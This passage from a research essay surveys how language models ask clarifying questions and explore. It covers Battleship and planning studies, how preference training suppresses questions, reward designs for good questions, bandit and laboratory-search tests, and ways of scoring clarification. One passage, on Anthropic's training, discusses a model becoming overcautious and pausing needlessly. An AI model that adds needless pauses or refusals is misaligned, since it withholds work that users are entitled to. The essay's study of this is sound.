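The best of the four models, GPT-6.1 Sol, had an average loss of 0.03 when it received all the facts at the start. When it had to ask for them, its first plan had an average loss of 0.60 and was unworkable in 58% of tasks. It asked for 39% of the facts that mattered and 27% of the twins. For Gemini 3.8 Flash the figures were 36% and 31%, and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash they were 36% and 29%. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. On the 17 largest tasks that the researchers could solve exactly, GPT-6.1 Sol asked more than 11 questions per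 task, but its preference for facts that mattered nearly disappeared. It asked for 24% of them and 21% of the twins.

The comparison with twins is probably too harsh. The fact about vehicle 2 is worthless because its new return time happens to be 10:40. A planner that did not yet know the time might have had good reason to ask, since a return time of 9:00 could have ruined the plan. The value of information is an average over all the answers the asker thinks possible, whereas Tang and colleagues mostly compare the outdated record with the truth. An ideal planner would therefore ask about some twins too. The results also come from a first version of work in progress, with one run per task. Still, the models missed most of the facts that mattered, and these misses affected their first plans far more than any weakness in planning did.

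GPT-5's success at Battleship is compatible with GPT-6.1 Sol's difficulty with the vehicle schedule. In Battleship, a player can find a good question by looking for one that divides the remaining possibilities about equally. No such shortcut works for the vehicle schedule, where the planner has to consider how each possible answer would change the plan.

### Following the formula without calculating it

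A system can behave in a way consistent with the formula without calculating anything like it. Suppose a player has learned one rule for guessing games: ask whether the answer is in one half of the remaining candidates. When all the candidates are equally likely, she gains a full bit of information from each question, even if she has never heard of entropy. A language model could have learned the same rule from the many games of Twenty Questions in its training data.

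Unequal probabilities would show whether a system is following the rule. If there is a 50% chance that the user means Luigi's and the other nine restaurants share the rest equally, the best question is "Is it Luigi's?", which gains 1 bit. Asking whether it is one of any five of the ten gains only 0.85 bits. Changing the stakes, as in the earlier test with the deposit, would show whether a system only reduces uncertainty, but high average gains in a board game don't reveal either behavior.

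Step-by-step reasoning gives some indication of how a model chooses its questions. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) had small models identify one of 40 large cities by asking up to 30 yes/no questions. When Qwen3-8B could see which cities remained, it gained 0.65 bits of information per turn if it reasoned in writing first and 0.42 if it did not. When it could see only the earlier questions and answers, it found the city in 94% of games with reasoning and 8% without.

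Written reasoning is not essential, however, because Llama-3.1-8B found the city in 81% of the games without the list and without reasoning. Pedrozo and colleagues also examined the questions that the Qwen models considered and rejected in their reasoning. The smaller model considered more candidates, while the larger one produced better candidates and chose among them more decisively. Comparing possible questions is part of what the formula requires, so this is some evidence that the models use a similar process, although a model can write out several options and still choose by habit.

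Grand and colleagues added programs that calculate the value of a question outside the model. Llama-4-Scout writes ten questions, and the code works out how much information each would provide and discards nine. The model itself is unchanged and can still write a question about a row whose contents are already known, but the model and code together almost never ask one. If asking only when information is missing counts towards agency, it counts for the combined system, in which people wrote the code that checks the questions.

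GPT-5 had no such code when it played alone, so whatever made its questions good was in the model. Outside calculation barely helped it, which fits the suggestion that it was already doing something similar. But its scores would fit equally well if it had instead learned many rules for asking good questions in games.

These experiments also don't show that a model would look for information without being told to. The instructions in the Battleship study told the Captain to ask whatever would "gain the most information possible", and Tang and colleagues told their models to ask before planning because the first plan would count.

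## How do language models come to ask, or not to ask?

Learning to predict text makes a model likely to output questions where people asked them. Further training on example replies and ratings can change how often the model asks and when in a conversation it does so. Developers can also write general rules about asking, or a prompt that states exactly when the model must ask.

### How often models ask, and where

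In *Grounding Gaps*, Shaikh and colleagues compared people's questions with a model's in the same conversations, using 100 each from emotional support chats, English lessons and appeals for charitable donations. Whenever it was the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turn, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message in that role. GPT-4 then sorted the human and model messages into clarifying questions, follow-up questions, acknowledgements such as "I understand", and everything else. On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain any of the first three.

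The difference between people and the model depended on the kind of conversation. Supporters asked a follow-up question in 28% of their messages and the model in 11%, but in the English lessons the rates were almost equal, at 12.0% for the teachers and 11.6% for the model. Clarifying questions were rare even among people. Teachers asked them most often, in 3.8% of their messages. The model asked them in 0.6% of its messages in the lessons and never in the other two kinds of conversation.

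Two speakers can ask equally often but at different moments. Shaikh and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of turns on which the human and the model match, meaning both asked or neither did. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would match if each asked at the same rate but at random moments. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For follow-ups in the English lessons, it was only 0.17. At these rates, that means the model asked at about a quarter of the points where the teacher asked, compared with about 12% if its timing had been random. Between humans, kappa averaged about 0.38 on the emotional support chats.

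The researchers then added instructions telling GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying questions when necessary and follow-ups to keep the conversation going. In the support chats, its follow-ups rose from 11% of messages to 42%, one and a half times the human supporters' rate. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.12 to 0.26. Shaikh and colleagues call the improvement in agreement minimal. That seems harsh for follow-ups but is fair for clarifying questions, which rose from none to 1.2% of messages, with agreement slightly worse than chance.

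### What training changed

OpenAI's models asked follow-up questions at different rates. A version of GPT-3.5 trained with an older method asked them in 29% of its support messages, about as often as people, while GPT-4 asked them in 12%. OpenAI had not published enough about its training to explain the difference, so Shaikh and colleagues trained a small open model, Mistral 7B. They saved ten versions during each of the two usual training stages and ran every version through the support conversations.

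The first stage, imitating example replies, had no measurable effect on agreement with people. The second used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two replies to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The more DPO the model received, the less it agreed with people about when to use follow-ups (correlation −0.70), clarifying questions (−0.78) and acknowledgements (−0.89).

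In these experiments, preference optimisation mostly changed where the acts occurred, and had a smaller effect on how often they did. After DPO, follow-ups fell from 20% to 16% of messages, but acknowledgements rose from 12% to 19%. Clarifying questions rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, although they were too rare for this to mean much. Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama models trained with human feedback. In these models, DPO reduced the frequency of the three acts by 12% and agreement by 43%. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), another common method, reduced them by 7% and 39%.

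The training data may explain part of this. Only 11.83% of the samples in UltraChat, the set of example conversations, included an assistant reply with any question in it. For UltraFeedback, the set of ranked replies, the figure was 18.35%. Within UltraFeedback, questions appeared in 13.77% of preferred replies and 18.35% of rejected ones, so the rankings themselves favoured replies without questions. (The paper gives 18.35% both for the whole set and for the rejected replies alone. These can hardly both be right, but the difference between preferred and rejected replies does not depend on the overall figure.)

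These results are useful mainly as evidence that ordinary training choices can unintentionally affect how often models ask questions. They do not show how often current assistants ask, because GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B are long out of date.

### Conversations with real users

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) studied logs of people talking to OpenAI's models through Bing Chat and WildChat, a service that offered free access in exchange for the data. It reports that the models were three times less likely than humans to clarify and sixteen times less likely to make follow-up requests.

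The humans in this comparison are the models' users. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and models in 2%. The paper's example of a follow-up is a user who receives a story and asks, "Can you make it longer?" Someone who wants a story will naturally make more such requests than the assistant writing it, so much of the sixteenfold difference in follow-ups may come from the two roles.

A third set of conversations, MultiWOZ, allows a better comparison because a person plays the assistant. These human assistants also clarified in 2% of their turns, but their users corrected a misunderstanding in only 3% of turns, compared with 18% for users of the language models. The human assistants may have asked at better moments, or their users may have made clearer requests. *Navigating Rifts* warns that differences between the tasks make direct comparison difficult. A language model also classified the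 turns, with some errors. Still, the result is another reason not to judge a system by how often it asks.

Models also dealt with unclear requests by giving more than the user had reasonably asked for, which they did in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. For example, a model that receives "Book us a table for Friday" could list the free tables for both this Friday and next Friday. The user has more to read, but she can choose the right evening without answering a question. So a model that doesn't ask may still have noticed that the request was unclear.

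### Why ratings of single replies count against questions

Suppose a rater sees the booking request with two possible replies: "Done, you have a table this Friday at seven" and "This Friday or next?" The first looks like a finished job, but the rater never sees the booking that would follow the user's answer to the second. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that raters who judge one step of a conversation tend to agree on qualities such as accuracy, relevance and clarity, and that this agreement favours replies that are immediately relevant to the prompt.

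The harm from a wrong guess usually appears later, so a rating of the first reply alone does not measure it. In the WildChat logs, about 12% of turns showed signs that something had gone wrong, but the rate was 30% for turns that immediately followed one of these. Among people who used the service more than once, 10.7% of sessions began with the user rewording or correcting a request from the previous half hour.

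Showing raters the later turns would help, but they would also need to record how much better one outcome is than another. In the previous section's example, 70% of users mean this Friday, but asking is still better on average because a wrong booking is so much worse than an extra question. If every user saw how both conversations ended and chose the one she preferred, 70% would choose the guess, because it gave them the right table without a question. Training on these choices would therefore favour guessing, even though it saves the majority only a little time and gives the minority a table on the wrong evening.

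Several newer methods score a question by what happens after it. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi simulated future turns and used them to decide which reply to prefer in training. CollabLLM, by Shirley Wu and colleagues, included later turns in the reward. Either method can give the question "This Friday or next?" credit for the correct booking it makes possible.

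### One reward, step by step

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, rewarded a model for asking questions that uncovered hidden information. They adapted writing tasks devised by professionals in 25 fields. They gave the model the objective and the facts a user would normally provide, but hid the expert's recommended procedure and the requirements for the finished document. Another language model, which had all of this information, played the user.

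One task was to write a plan for teaching maths to Year 2 pupils. With an invented question, the reward works like this:

1. The model reads the objective, the curriculum and some notes on what the children can already do. It cannot see that the plan must include short quizzes during lessons.
2. It asks, "Do you want to test the children as you go along?"
3. The simulated user lists the hidden sentences it would use to answer. The list includes the one about quizzes.
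4. Because the list contains at least one hidden sentence, the question earns a reward of 1. If the model had asked which year group the plan was for, the answer would have been in the text it had already read. The list would have been empty and the reward 0.
5. The model can ask up to five questions, each with its own reward. PPO then adjusts it so that questions which earned more than expected become more likely.

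The average reward stayed near zero for the first ten training steps, then rose to between 0.7 and 0.8 by about the thirty-fifth. To test whether the questions were useful, the researchers had GPT-4o write each document using the answers and had another model check it against the hidden requirements. The documents met 65% of the requirements on average, compared with 50% when the questions came from the same model, Qwen-2.5-7B, before this training. A version trained to imitate synthetic conversations full of questions scored 46%, slightly worse than the original. Imitating examples evidently did not teach the model what to ask in a new task.

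Unlike a rating of a single reply, this reward depends on whether information is actually missing. But it gives the same credit for asking about a trivial detail as for asking about an essential one, and it doesn't penalise asking. The formula doesn't even rule out credit for asking again about a sentence the user has already revealed. Every task also had something hidden, so a model could earn a high reward by learning to ask every time, without learning to recognise when it had enough information.

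One of the trained model's questions about the maths lessons began "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework", which asks the teacher to solve the problem she wanted help with. The simulated user could answer because it had the expert's procedure, but a real teacher might not be able to. Three human judges still preferred the trained model's questions to those of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, in 62% of comparisons and preferred o3-mini's in 20%. The judges had been told to favour questions that would inspire ideas in a brainstorming session, so the result is weak evidence that users would find the questions helpful in other settings.

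### Rewards that discourage poor questions

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a model to ask about incomplete reports of software faults. They first removed information from real reports and found that a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Missing error details, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, appeared to do the most harm. The researchers then gave each set of questions four scores:

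- the share that did not ask for something already in the report
- the share that were neither generic nor similar to one another
- the share that the full report could answer
- how much the kind of information requested tended to matter for fixing the fault

The reward was the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that failed an early check scored zero on the later ones. Without that rule, the model could have scored well for answerability by asking for information already in the report.

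The trained model asked 3.0 questions per report, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. The agent then fixed 36.8% of faults with the trained model and 35.6% with GPT-5. That is a difference of three faults across 250 reports, so the two models were about equally useful. A language model with the full report answered both models' questions, and a real user might have known less.

The reward affected how many questions the model asked. It asked 1.5 per report when it had only imitated examples, 2.2 when the reward left out importance, and 2.5 when the reward left out answerability. The answerability score also made a large difference to how many faults the agent fixed. Without it, the agent fixed 24.4%, barely more than the 22.4% it fixed with no questions. For one report, the fully trained model asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only questions that the full report could not answer. Vijayvargiya and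 colleagues suggest that the model's silence was a by-product of penalties for poor questions, and that it had not explicitly learned to hold back.

Whether a question is answerable and important still does not show how much it helped. The reward in *CLEAT* measures this directly by comparing two ways of continuing from the same point in a conversation, with the same hidden user goal. In some runs the model first asks about a particular item, and in the others it carries on as it would have anyway, which may include asking something of its own. The value of the question is

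average result after asking − average result after carrying on

Suppose the booking system gets the evening right in seven out of ten runs when it books without asking, and in nine out of ten when it asks first. If a correct booking is worth 1, the question is worth 0.2, minus any penalty for taking the user's time. If the system ignored every answer, the question would be worth nothing. The value-of-information formula in the previous section assumes that the asker makes the best use of the answer, but this measure depends on how the model actually uses it. The same question can become more valuable as the model learns to use answers better, so the researchers repeat the comparison throughout training.

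The researchers use the results to train both the model and a small separate program, called a controller, that predicts the value of each possible question. The controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and has the system ask it only if that value is above zero. On simulated travel planning, the full system scored 63.7%, compared with 26.7% for the original model, Qwen3-4B, and 50.5% for the best alternative method. The trained model scored 59.5% without the controller, so most of the improvement came from training the model. When the researchers instead used expected information gain to guide the training, results were worse in all six settings they compared, and in two of them worse than with no guidance.

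This is the kind of training that Butlin's account of agency requires, so a learned origin does not rule out agency. But developers still decide a lot. In *CLEAT*, they supplied a fixed list of things to ask about and a component that words the controller's questions, and they tested the system only with simulated users. The designers of each task set the penalty for taking the user's time, and a higher penalty would leave fewer questions with a value above zero.

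### Written rules and thresholds

Some developers publish general rules about when their models should ask questions. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on the blog thezvi, lists the original default as "Ask clarifying questions when necessary". A later version says to state assumptions and to ask "when appropriate", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* on the same blog.

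In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) connects asking to the risk of misunderstanding a task. A user who says "clean up my desktop" probably does not want the assistant to delete all her files, so the assistant should think about which actions depend on assumptions about what she wants, and ask "as appropriate". Words like "necessary" and "appropriate" do not specify how often a model should ask, so that still depends on how developers turn the rule into training and instructions.

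Anthropic takes a more direct approach in the training scenarios from the first section, where it reinforces Claude's choice to pause instead of assuming. It says that Claude's constitution, a document that shapes its training, favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. It also says that it wants to avoid too many pauses. Anthropic does not explain in its post how it scores a pause in training, or whether Claude also practises on clear requests where pausing would be a mistake. This matters because a model rewarded only for pausing could become cautious about everything, unless it is also penalised for needless pauses and so has to learn when a pause is needed.

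Rules can also be part of an agent's harness. One of Anthropic's examples is an instruction to flag any expense above a hundred dollars. If an employer lowered the limit to fifty, Claude would presumably flag more expenses to the user, even though the model hadn't changed.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested a rule based on the model's stated uncertainty. The agents shopped in a simulated store or did household tasks in a text simulation, and half of the tasks lacked a detail, as in "put a mug somewhere". Matsnev prompted the model to rate how incomplete the request was before each action. A rating of 0 meant nothing was missing, 0.5 meant the user probably had an unstated preference, and 1 meant critical details were missing. If the rating was 0.5 or higher, the model had to ask for clarification as its next action. The simulation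 then revealed the full task.

Matsnev also tried thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75. In the household simulation, GPT-5.1 asked questions on 62% of the incomplete tasks at the lowest threshold, 48% at the middle one and 4% at the highest. Only the threshold in its prompt changed.

Other models responded less regularly. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked questions in 98%, 93% and 98% of the same kind of task as the threshold rose. The prompt states the threshold, so a model may base its rating partly on whether it is going to ask. The ratings were also sometimes a poor guide to whether anything was missing. In the store, with the threshold at 0.5, GPT-5.1 asked about only a tenth of the incomplete requests, and nearly three quarters of the requests it asked about were already complete.

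Developers can change how often a model asks questions through rewards, rules or a single number in a prompt, so frequent questions are poor evidence of curiosity. If one assistant asks twice as often as another, its developers may have set a smaller penalty for questions. A low rate is also poor evidence that a model cannot detect missing information, since a few added instructions nearly quadrupled GPT-3.5's follow-up questions.

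A question can serve a purpose even when it follows a general rule. A hotel may require its receptionists to confirm the date on every call, and a receptionist who follows the rule may still need the date and use it to make the right booking. Since the rule has her ask every caller, we can't tell from it whether she would have asked this one anyway.

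## Can a system trained by imitation investigate situations it has never seen?

If a learned system only copies patterns of questioning, its questions should stop being useful where its training examples give no guidance, just as a receptionist who can only repeat her predecessor's questions won't know what to ask when a caller raises something her predecessor never dealt with. A system that has learned how to find things out should be able to investigate an unfamiliar situation and act on what it discovers.

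Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether networks that learned only by imitation could investigate situations they had never seen, in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They compared the problem to asking whether someone could become a scientist just by reading a textbook about earlier experiments.

### Copying an expert who experiments

Their simplest simulation has five variables, A to E, some of which influence others. The influences and their strengths change with each episode, and there is some random variation. Watching the variables is not enough to discover the influences. For example, D and E might rise together only because A affects both. To find out whether D affects E, someone has to set D and see what happens to E.

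An episode in the training data goes like this:

1. An expert program has five turns to experiment. It picks a variable at random, sets it to 4 or −4, and observes all five values. It then does the same with the next variable in order, until it has set each one once.
2. The simulation names a goal, such as making E as high as possible.
3. The expert works out from its results which variable to set, and to what value, and does so.

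Training on records of these episodes makes the network assign higher probability to the expert's actions, given everything that happened before them. The network takes no actions of its own until the test.

In training, D never influenced E, directly or indirectly. In the test it did, and in one version setting D was the best way to raise E. The expert had never had a reason to set D to raise E, so a network that had only learned which variables go with which goals would choose wrongly. The network also couldn't treat the variables as interchangeable, because it had separate inputs and outputs for each.

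The network earned close to the highest possible reward in the test, so it must have learned about the new influence from its own experiments. Lampinen and colleagues also checked for shortcuts by comparing its choices with those of four simpler strategies. One repeated whichever experiment had produced the highest value of the goal variable. Another repeated the experiment that had changed the goal variable most, reversing it if the change was downward. The other two relied on correlations between the variables. The network's choices agreed with the best possible choice significantly more often than with any of these strategies. It therefore wasn't using one of the obvious shortcuts, though it might have used one that nobody tested.

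When the researchers had the network watch instead of experiment, in both training and testing, its performance fell sharply, so it had been using the results of its experiments to make its choices. Variety in the training data also mattered. The original data covered 1,277 possible patterns of influence. With 428, the network did less well with the new link, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of having fitted its examples too closely. The same training method can evidently produce a general procedure or a narrow habit, depending on how varied the examples are.

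A second experiment used ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. A signal marked these five, and the expert experimented only on them. The researchers kept some of the 252 possible combinations of five variables out of the training data. When tested on these combinations, the network set each marked variable once, left the others alone, and then used the results to reach the goal.

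### Pictures, explanations and a language model

Lampinen and colleagues also used a more complex task in which the network received an image of a room containing objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. In each episode only one of these features counted, and the network earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in that feature. In the first several trials it had a magic wand, which it could use, for example, to change one object's colour before picking it up to test whether that earned a reward. In the final trial it had no wand, and each object was unique in a different feature.

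The network succeeded with combinations of features that were not in its training data. It also succeeded at a harder version of the task, in which it had to change one object to make another unique and then pick up the unique one. The test required this for all three features, while training had required it for at most two.

However, the network had also been trained to predict explanations, such as that an object was correct because of its shape. Networks without this training learned much less readily. In a related experiment, every rewarded object in the training data was unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so any of the three could have been the reason for the reward. The networks later chose objects by the feature in the explanations they had learned to predict, whether shape or texture.

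Finally, the researchers gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four example episodes in which only two of the three features mattered, but the test depended on the third. Chinchilla could find and use the third feature if the examples included explanations of the results or step-by-step reasoning, and did so most reliably with both. Without either, it failed to apply the strategy to the third feature. For each condition, the researchers had sampled ten sets of examples and kept the one that worked best on the familiar features, so the results reflect what the model could do with a good prompt.

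In these examples, the expert always tested colour, then shape, then texture, so Chinchilla had seen texture tested four times even when texture was never the right feature. When the expert instead stopped experimenting once it had found the right feature, the examples with texture held out contained no test of texture, and none had more than one failed experiment. Chinchilla could use an experiment it had seen when the result was new, but its success with texture fell drastically when the examples left out that test.

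### What the network copied and what it worked out

The five-variable experiment has a similar limit. The expert's investigation was a fixed sequence, apart from where it started and whether it set each variable high or low, so no experiment depended on the result of the one before. The network received the goal only after it had finished experimenting, so it could not have chosen experiments to suit the goal. Nothing in its training would have led it to skip a step, even if someone had given it every influence in advance. In this sense, a booking system that asks every caller the same five questions is also investigating, even if it already has the answers.

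The network's use of the results is what carried over to new situations. This is still a considerable achievement, because something the network had just observed led it to choose an action that its examples had never paired with that goal.

In the ten-variable experiment, the network investigated different variables in different cases, but the signal marked which ones. "Set each marked variable once" is a short rule that works for any combination. Learning it from examples takes more than memorising sequences, and Lampinen and colleagues are right to count this as generalisation. But a clerk who fills in the highlighted boxes on a form can also handle new combinations without knowing which facts are missing. The visual task comes closer to investigation that responds to findings, because its expert stopped testing features once it had found the right one, although "stop when you get a reward"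 is also a short rule.

Pattern-following can therefore still explain the network's information-seeking, but only if patterns can be general enough to amount to a method. The network learned a procedure and applied it where the details were new, rather than matching whole situations to ones in its training data. For the agency reading, there is good evidence that a system can use information in new ways, but little evidence that it can tell what information it needs.

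The results also challenge theories that judge agency only by how a system was trained. On Butlin's account, described earlier, this network is not an agent, because its training did not depend on the results of its own actions. Yet it experiments and uses what it finds to reach a goal in a way that its training examples never showed. Lampinen and colleagues regard this kind of generalisation as a key aspect of agency.

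They also reply to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that a system trained only to fit observed data can learn associations but cannot reason about actions and experiments. They point out that the data may contain other people's experiments. Reading about an experiment in a scientific paper still provides experimental results, and language models train on a great many such reports. This is a convincing reply to the claim that imitation could never be enough, but tests are still needed to show whether the models people use have learned to investigate well. Those tests must provide no expert demonstrations and no signals marking what matters.

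### Exploring in simple choice problems

Such tests often use a multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. A player faces several buttons, each of which pays out with a fixed probability she doesn't know, and tries to win as much as she can. She learns about a button only by pressing it, so she has to balance exploiting the button that has done best so far against exploring others that might be better. Exploring is a way of seeking information, and it often means giving up likely winnings to press a button that currently looks worse.

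Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave this problem to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the main version, one of five buttons paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. A player who always presses the button with the best average so far may never return to the best button if it pays nothing on its first press, which is 40% likely. A program that played this way never pressed the best button in the second half of the game in 48% of runs. For a standard algorithm called UCB, which favours buttons it has tried less, this happened in 2% of runs.

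In five of ten runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half. In some other set-ups, the model kept pressing all the buttons about equally and didn't use what it had learned. The model explored well in only one set-up, where GPT-4 had most of the preparation done for it. The prompt included a hint about the need to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and each button's average instead of the raw list of results.

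These models are now old, but later work found some of the same problems. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models without an explicit instruction to explore often settled early on a worse option. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used three search tasks with tempting but mediocre solutions near the start. In one task, the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve that has seven low hills and one tall, narrow peak. With 48 guesses, GPT-5 reached 72% of the maximum on average, while a program a few lines long reached 97% by spreading out most of its guesses and then searching around the best one.

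The researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so these scores probably understate what it can do, although more reasoning did not reliably help the smaller models. Its results on a task about searching a tree of hidden rewards are more revealing. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with a single run of 48 steps, and 0.94 when the researchers split the same 48 steps among four separate runs and kept the best result. An ideal searcher would gain nothing from this split, because it could make all the same moves in one run. The split apparently helped GPT-5 because it tended to commit to one branch, and four runs gave it four chances to pick a good one.

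### The names of the buttons

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) changed only the wording of the problem. In their simplest version, three options gave fixed rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best. They scored each model from 0 (always choosing the best option) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

When the options had meaningless names such as "f4tjo5", Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.15 or 0.16, about the same as UCB. When the researchers named the worst option "Highest" and the best one "Lowest", Qwen's score rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, depending on the story around the task, which means it mostly kept choosing the worst option. OLMo-3.1-32B, which had explored poorly even with meaningless names, scored 0.79 to 1. Gemini was much less affected, scoring 0.17 to 0.27, but it scored 0.56 in a task about recommending clothes,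 where the misleading names drew on general knowledge.

The pattern-following reading predicts this kind of sensitivity to surface wording. But Austin and colleagues go too far in treating any influence of the button names as a departure from rational choice. In ordinary life, a button marked "Highest" usually is the highest, and a person might reasonably trust it. The system's mistake was not using even one turn to check.

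Another of their results is harder to excuse this way. They subtracted 100 from every reward, so that the options gave rewards of −25, −50 and −75. This left the differences between the options unchanged, but the models explored considerably more. The models seem to have learned to expect that negative numbers are bad and positive ones are good enough. A person who did not know the scale might react similarly, but she too would be acting from habit rather than calculating the value of another try. With only ten runs per condition, the exact scores are uncertain.

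### Gathering evidence and using it

In a bandit problem, a low score could mean that a player gathered poor evidence or misused good evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that separates the two. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, and some buttons may be unavailable in a given round. The player then says which button is biased. Only this final answer counts, so the only reason to press a button is to gather evidence.

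The researchers calculated how often each player would have been right if they had made the best possible use of the evidence they gathered. Perfect play succeeds 67.8% of the time, and the gap between this rate and the calculated rate is the loss from poor gathering. The gap between the calculated rate and the player's actual success rate is the loss from poor use of the evidence.

People and the best models both succeeded in about 61% of games. Extended reasoning, in which a model writes out more of its working before it responds, mainly helped models use the evidence. Across eight models, it cut the loss from poor use of evidence by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor gathering by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning used evidence at least as well as people, but every model was worse than people at gathering it. Lampinen and colleagues' networks were similarly good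 at applying results but not at choosing what to test. GPT-5 asked informative questions in Battleship, so this imbalance need not appear in every task.

### Intending to explore

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing laboratory experiments. It used seven sets of published results, so a program could look up the outcome of each experiment. In one set, the model has ten rounds to find the combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature that work best.

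A statistical program can balance exploring and exploiting by giving each candidate the score

μ + 2σ

where μ is the predicted result and σ is the uncertainty of the prediction, so that a poorly understood candidate can win on its uncertainty. The language models did almost the opposite. They chose candidates close to those already tested, and avoided uncertain ones even more than a program that took no account of uncertainty.

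Yet 92% of the models' written reasoning mentioned exploring. How strongly a model expressed this intention was unrelated to how unusual its choices were, and only weakly related to how much new ground they covered. Explicitly telling the models to explore changed nothing. In Austin and colleagues' simpler problems, warning models about the names and also telling them to explore did work, probably because exploring three buttons only means pressing a different one. With thousands of combinations, a model also has to recognise which ones would be informative.

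Akke and colleagues then gave the models a tool that calculated the uncertainties, which helped somewhat. When they also removed the earlier results from the prompt, so that the models could access the data only through the tool, the models explored about as much as a standard exploring algorithm, and their choices matched their stated intentions more closely. The results did not clearly improve, since some of the problems reward staying close to what already works.

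The researchers conclude that the models sincerely intend to explore but lack the competence to do it. The 92% figure is poor evidence for sincerity, because a model that has read many accounts of experiments would probably write about exploring no matter what it then did. The experiment with the tool is better evidence. Once the models had a means of exploring, what they wrote about it helped predict what they chose, which would not have happened if they had only been imitating how scientists write. But the tool estimated the uncertainty for them, so the models still had not shown that they could work out for themselves what they knew little about.

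## How are systems that ask clarifying questions evaluated?

Researchers can calculate how much each press in a button game would reveal. They can't do the same for a question put to a user, because nobody can list everything the user might have meant by an ordinary request, so they need another way to tell good questions from bad ones.

A full evaluation of a system that asks clarifying questions has to cover whether it asks, what it asks, when it asks, and whether it uses the answer. A system that books restaurants, for example, can fail at each of these. It can ask for a date the user has already given, or guess one she hasn't. It can ask about something that doesn't affect the booking, such as what the dinner is for. It can ask which evening she wants after it has paid a deposit for the wrong one. And it can ask whether she means this Friday or next, be told "next", and still book this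 Friday.

### Removing a detail from a complete task

Researchers usually start with a complete task, delete a detail, and give the rest to the system. A simulated user, which may be a language model or a script, has the deleted detail and reveals it if the system asks. The researchers then score how much of the missing information the system recovers, and often whether it completes the task. Because they chose what to delete, they know what the system should ask about.

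Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, built 2,250 test items for coding agents by having the language model GPT-4o rewrite each of 750 programming problems three times. One version left out the goal, one left out technical requirements, and one replaced a precise term with a vague one such as "clean up". Three software engineers checked the items and discarded or rewrote about 12% of them. The simulated user is a script that pairs expected questions with prepared answers.

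GPT-4o wrote correct programs for 89% of problems when it had the deleted details, but for only 9% when it had to work from the ambiguous version without asking questions. Its success rate was lowest, at 7%, when the ambiguity came from vague terms.

### Whether to ask: an example with 100 requests

Suppose a booking assistant receives 100 requests, 30 of which lack a detail it needs. Researchers can describe its choices with four measures:

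- ask rate: the share of all requests on which it asks a question
- precision: the share of the requests it asks about that are incomplete
- recall: the share of incomplete requests that it asks about
- accuracy: the share of all requests on which it chooses correctly, by asking about an incomplete request or going ahead with a complete one

A selective system asks about 28 requests, including 24 of the 30 incomplete ones. Its precision is 24/28, or 86%, and its recall is 24/30, or 80%. It also correctly goes ahead with 66 of the 70 complete requests, so its accuracy is (24 + 66)/100, or 90%. The table compares it with three cruder systems.

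| System | Ask rate | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks selectively | 28% | 86% | 80% | 90% |
| Always asks | 100% | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Never asks | 0% | undefined | 0% | 70% |
| Asks about 28 requests at random (on average) | 28% | 30% | 28% | 59% |

Each measure can mislead when reported alone. The system that always asks has perfect recall, and one that never asks is 70% accurate because 70% of the requests are complete. The selective and random systems have the same ask rate, even though only the selective one responds to missing details. A system that asked a single question, about an incomplete request, would have 100% precision.

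Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives the selective system 0.83 and the system that always asks 0.46. But F1 doesn't measure how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the penalties are still 1 point for a question and 10 for a wrong booking, and guesses about missing details are wrong half the time, the selective system loses 28 points for its questions and an average of 30 for the six incomplete requests it misses, or 58 in total. The system that always asks loses 100. If a deposit raises the penalty for a wrong booking to 50, the selective system loses 178 points and the system that always asks still loses 100, so the system with the lower F1 is then the better one to use.

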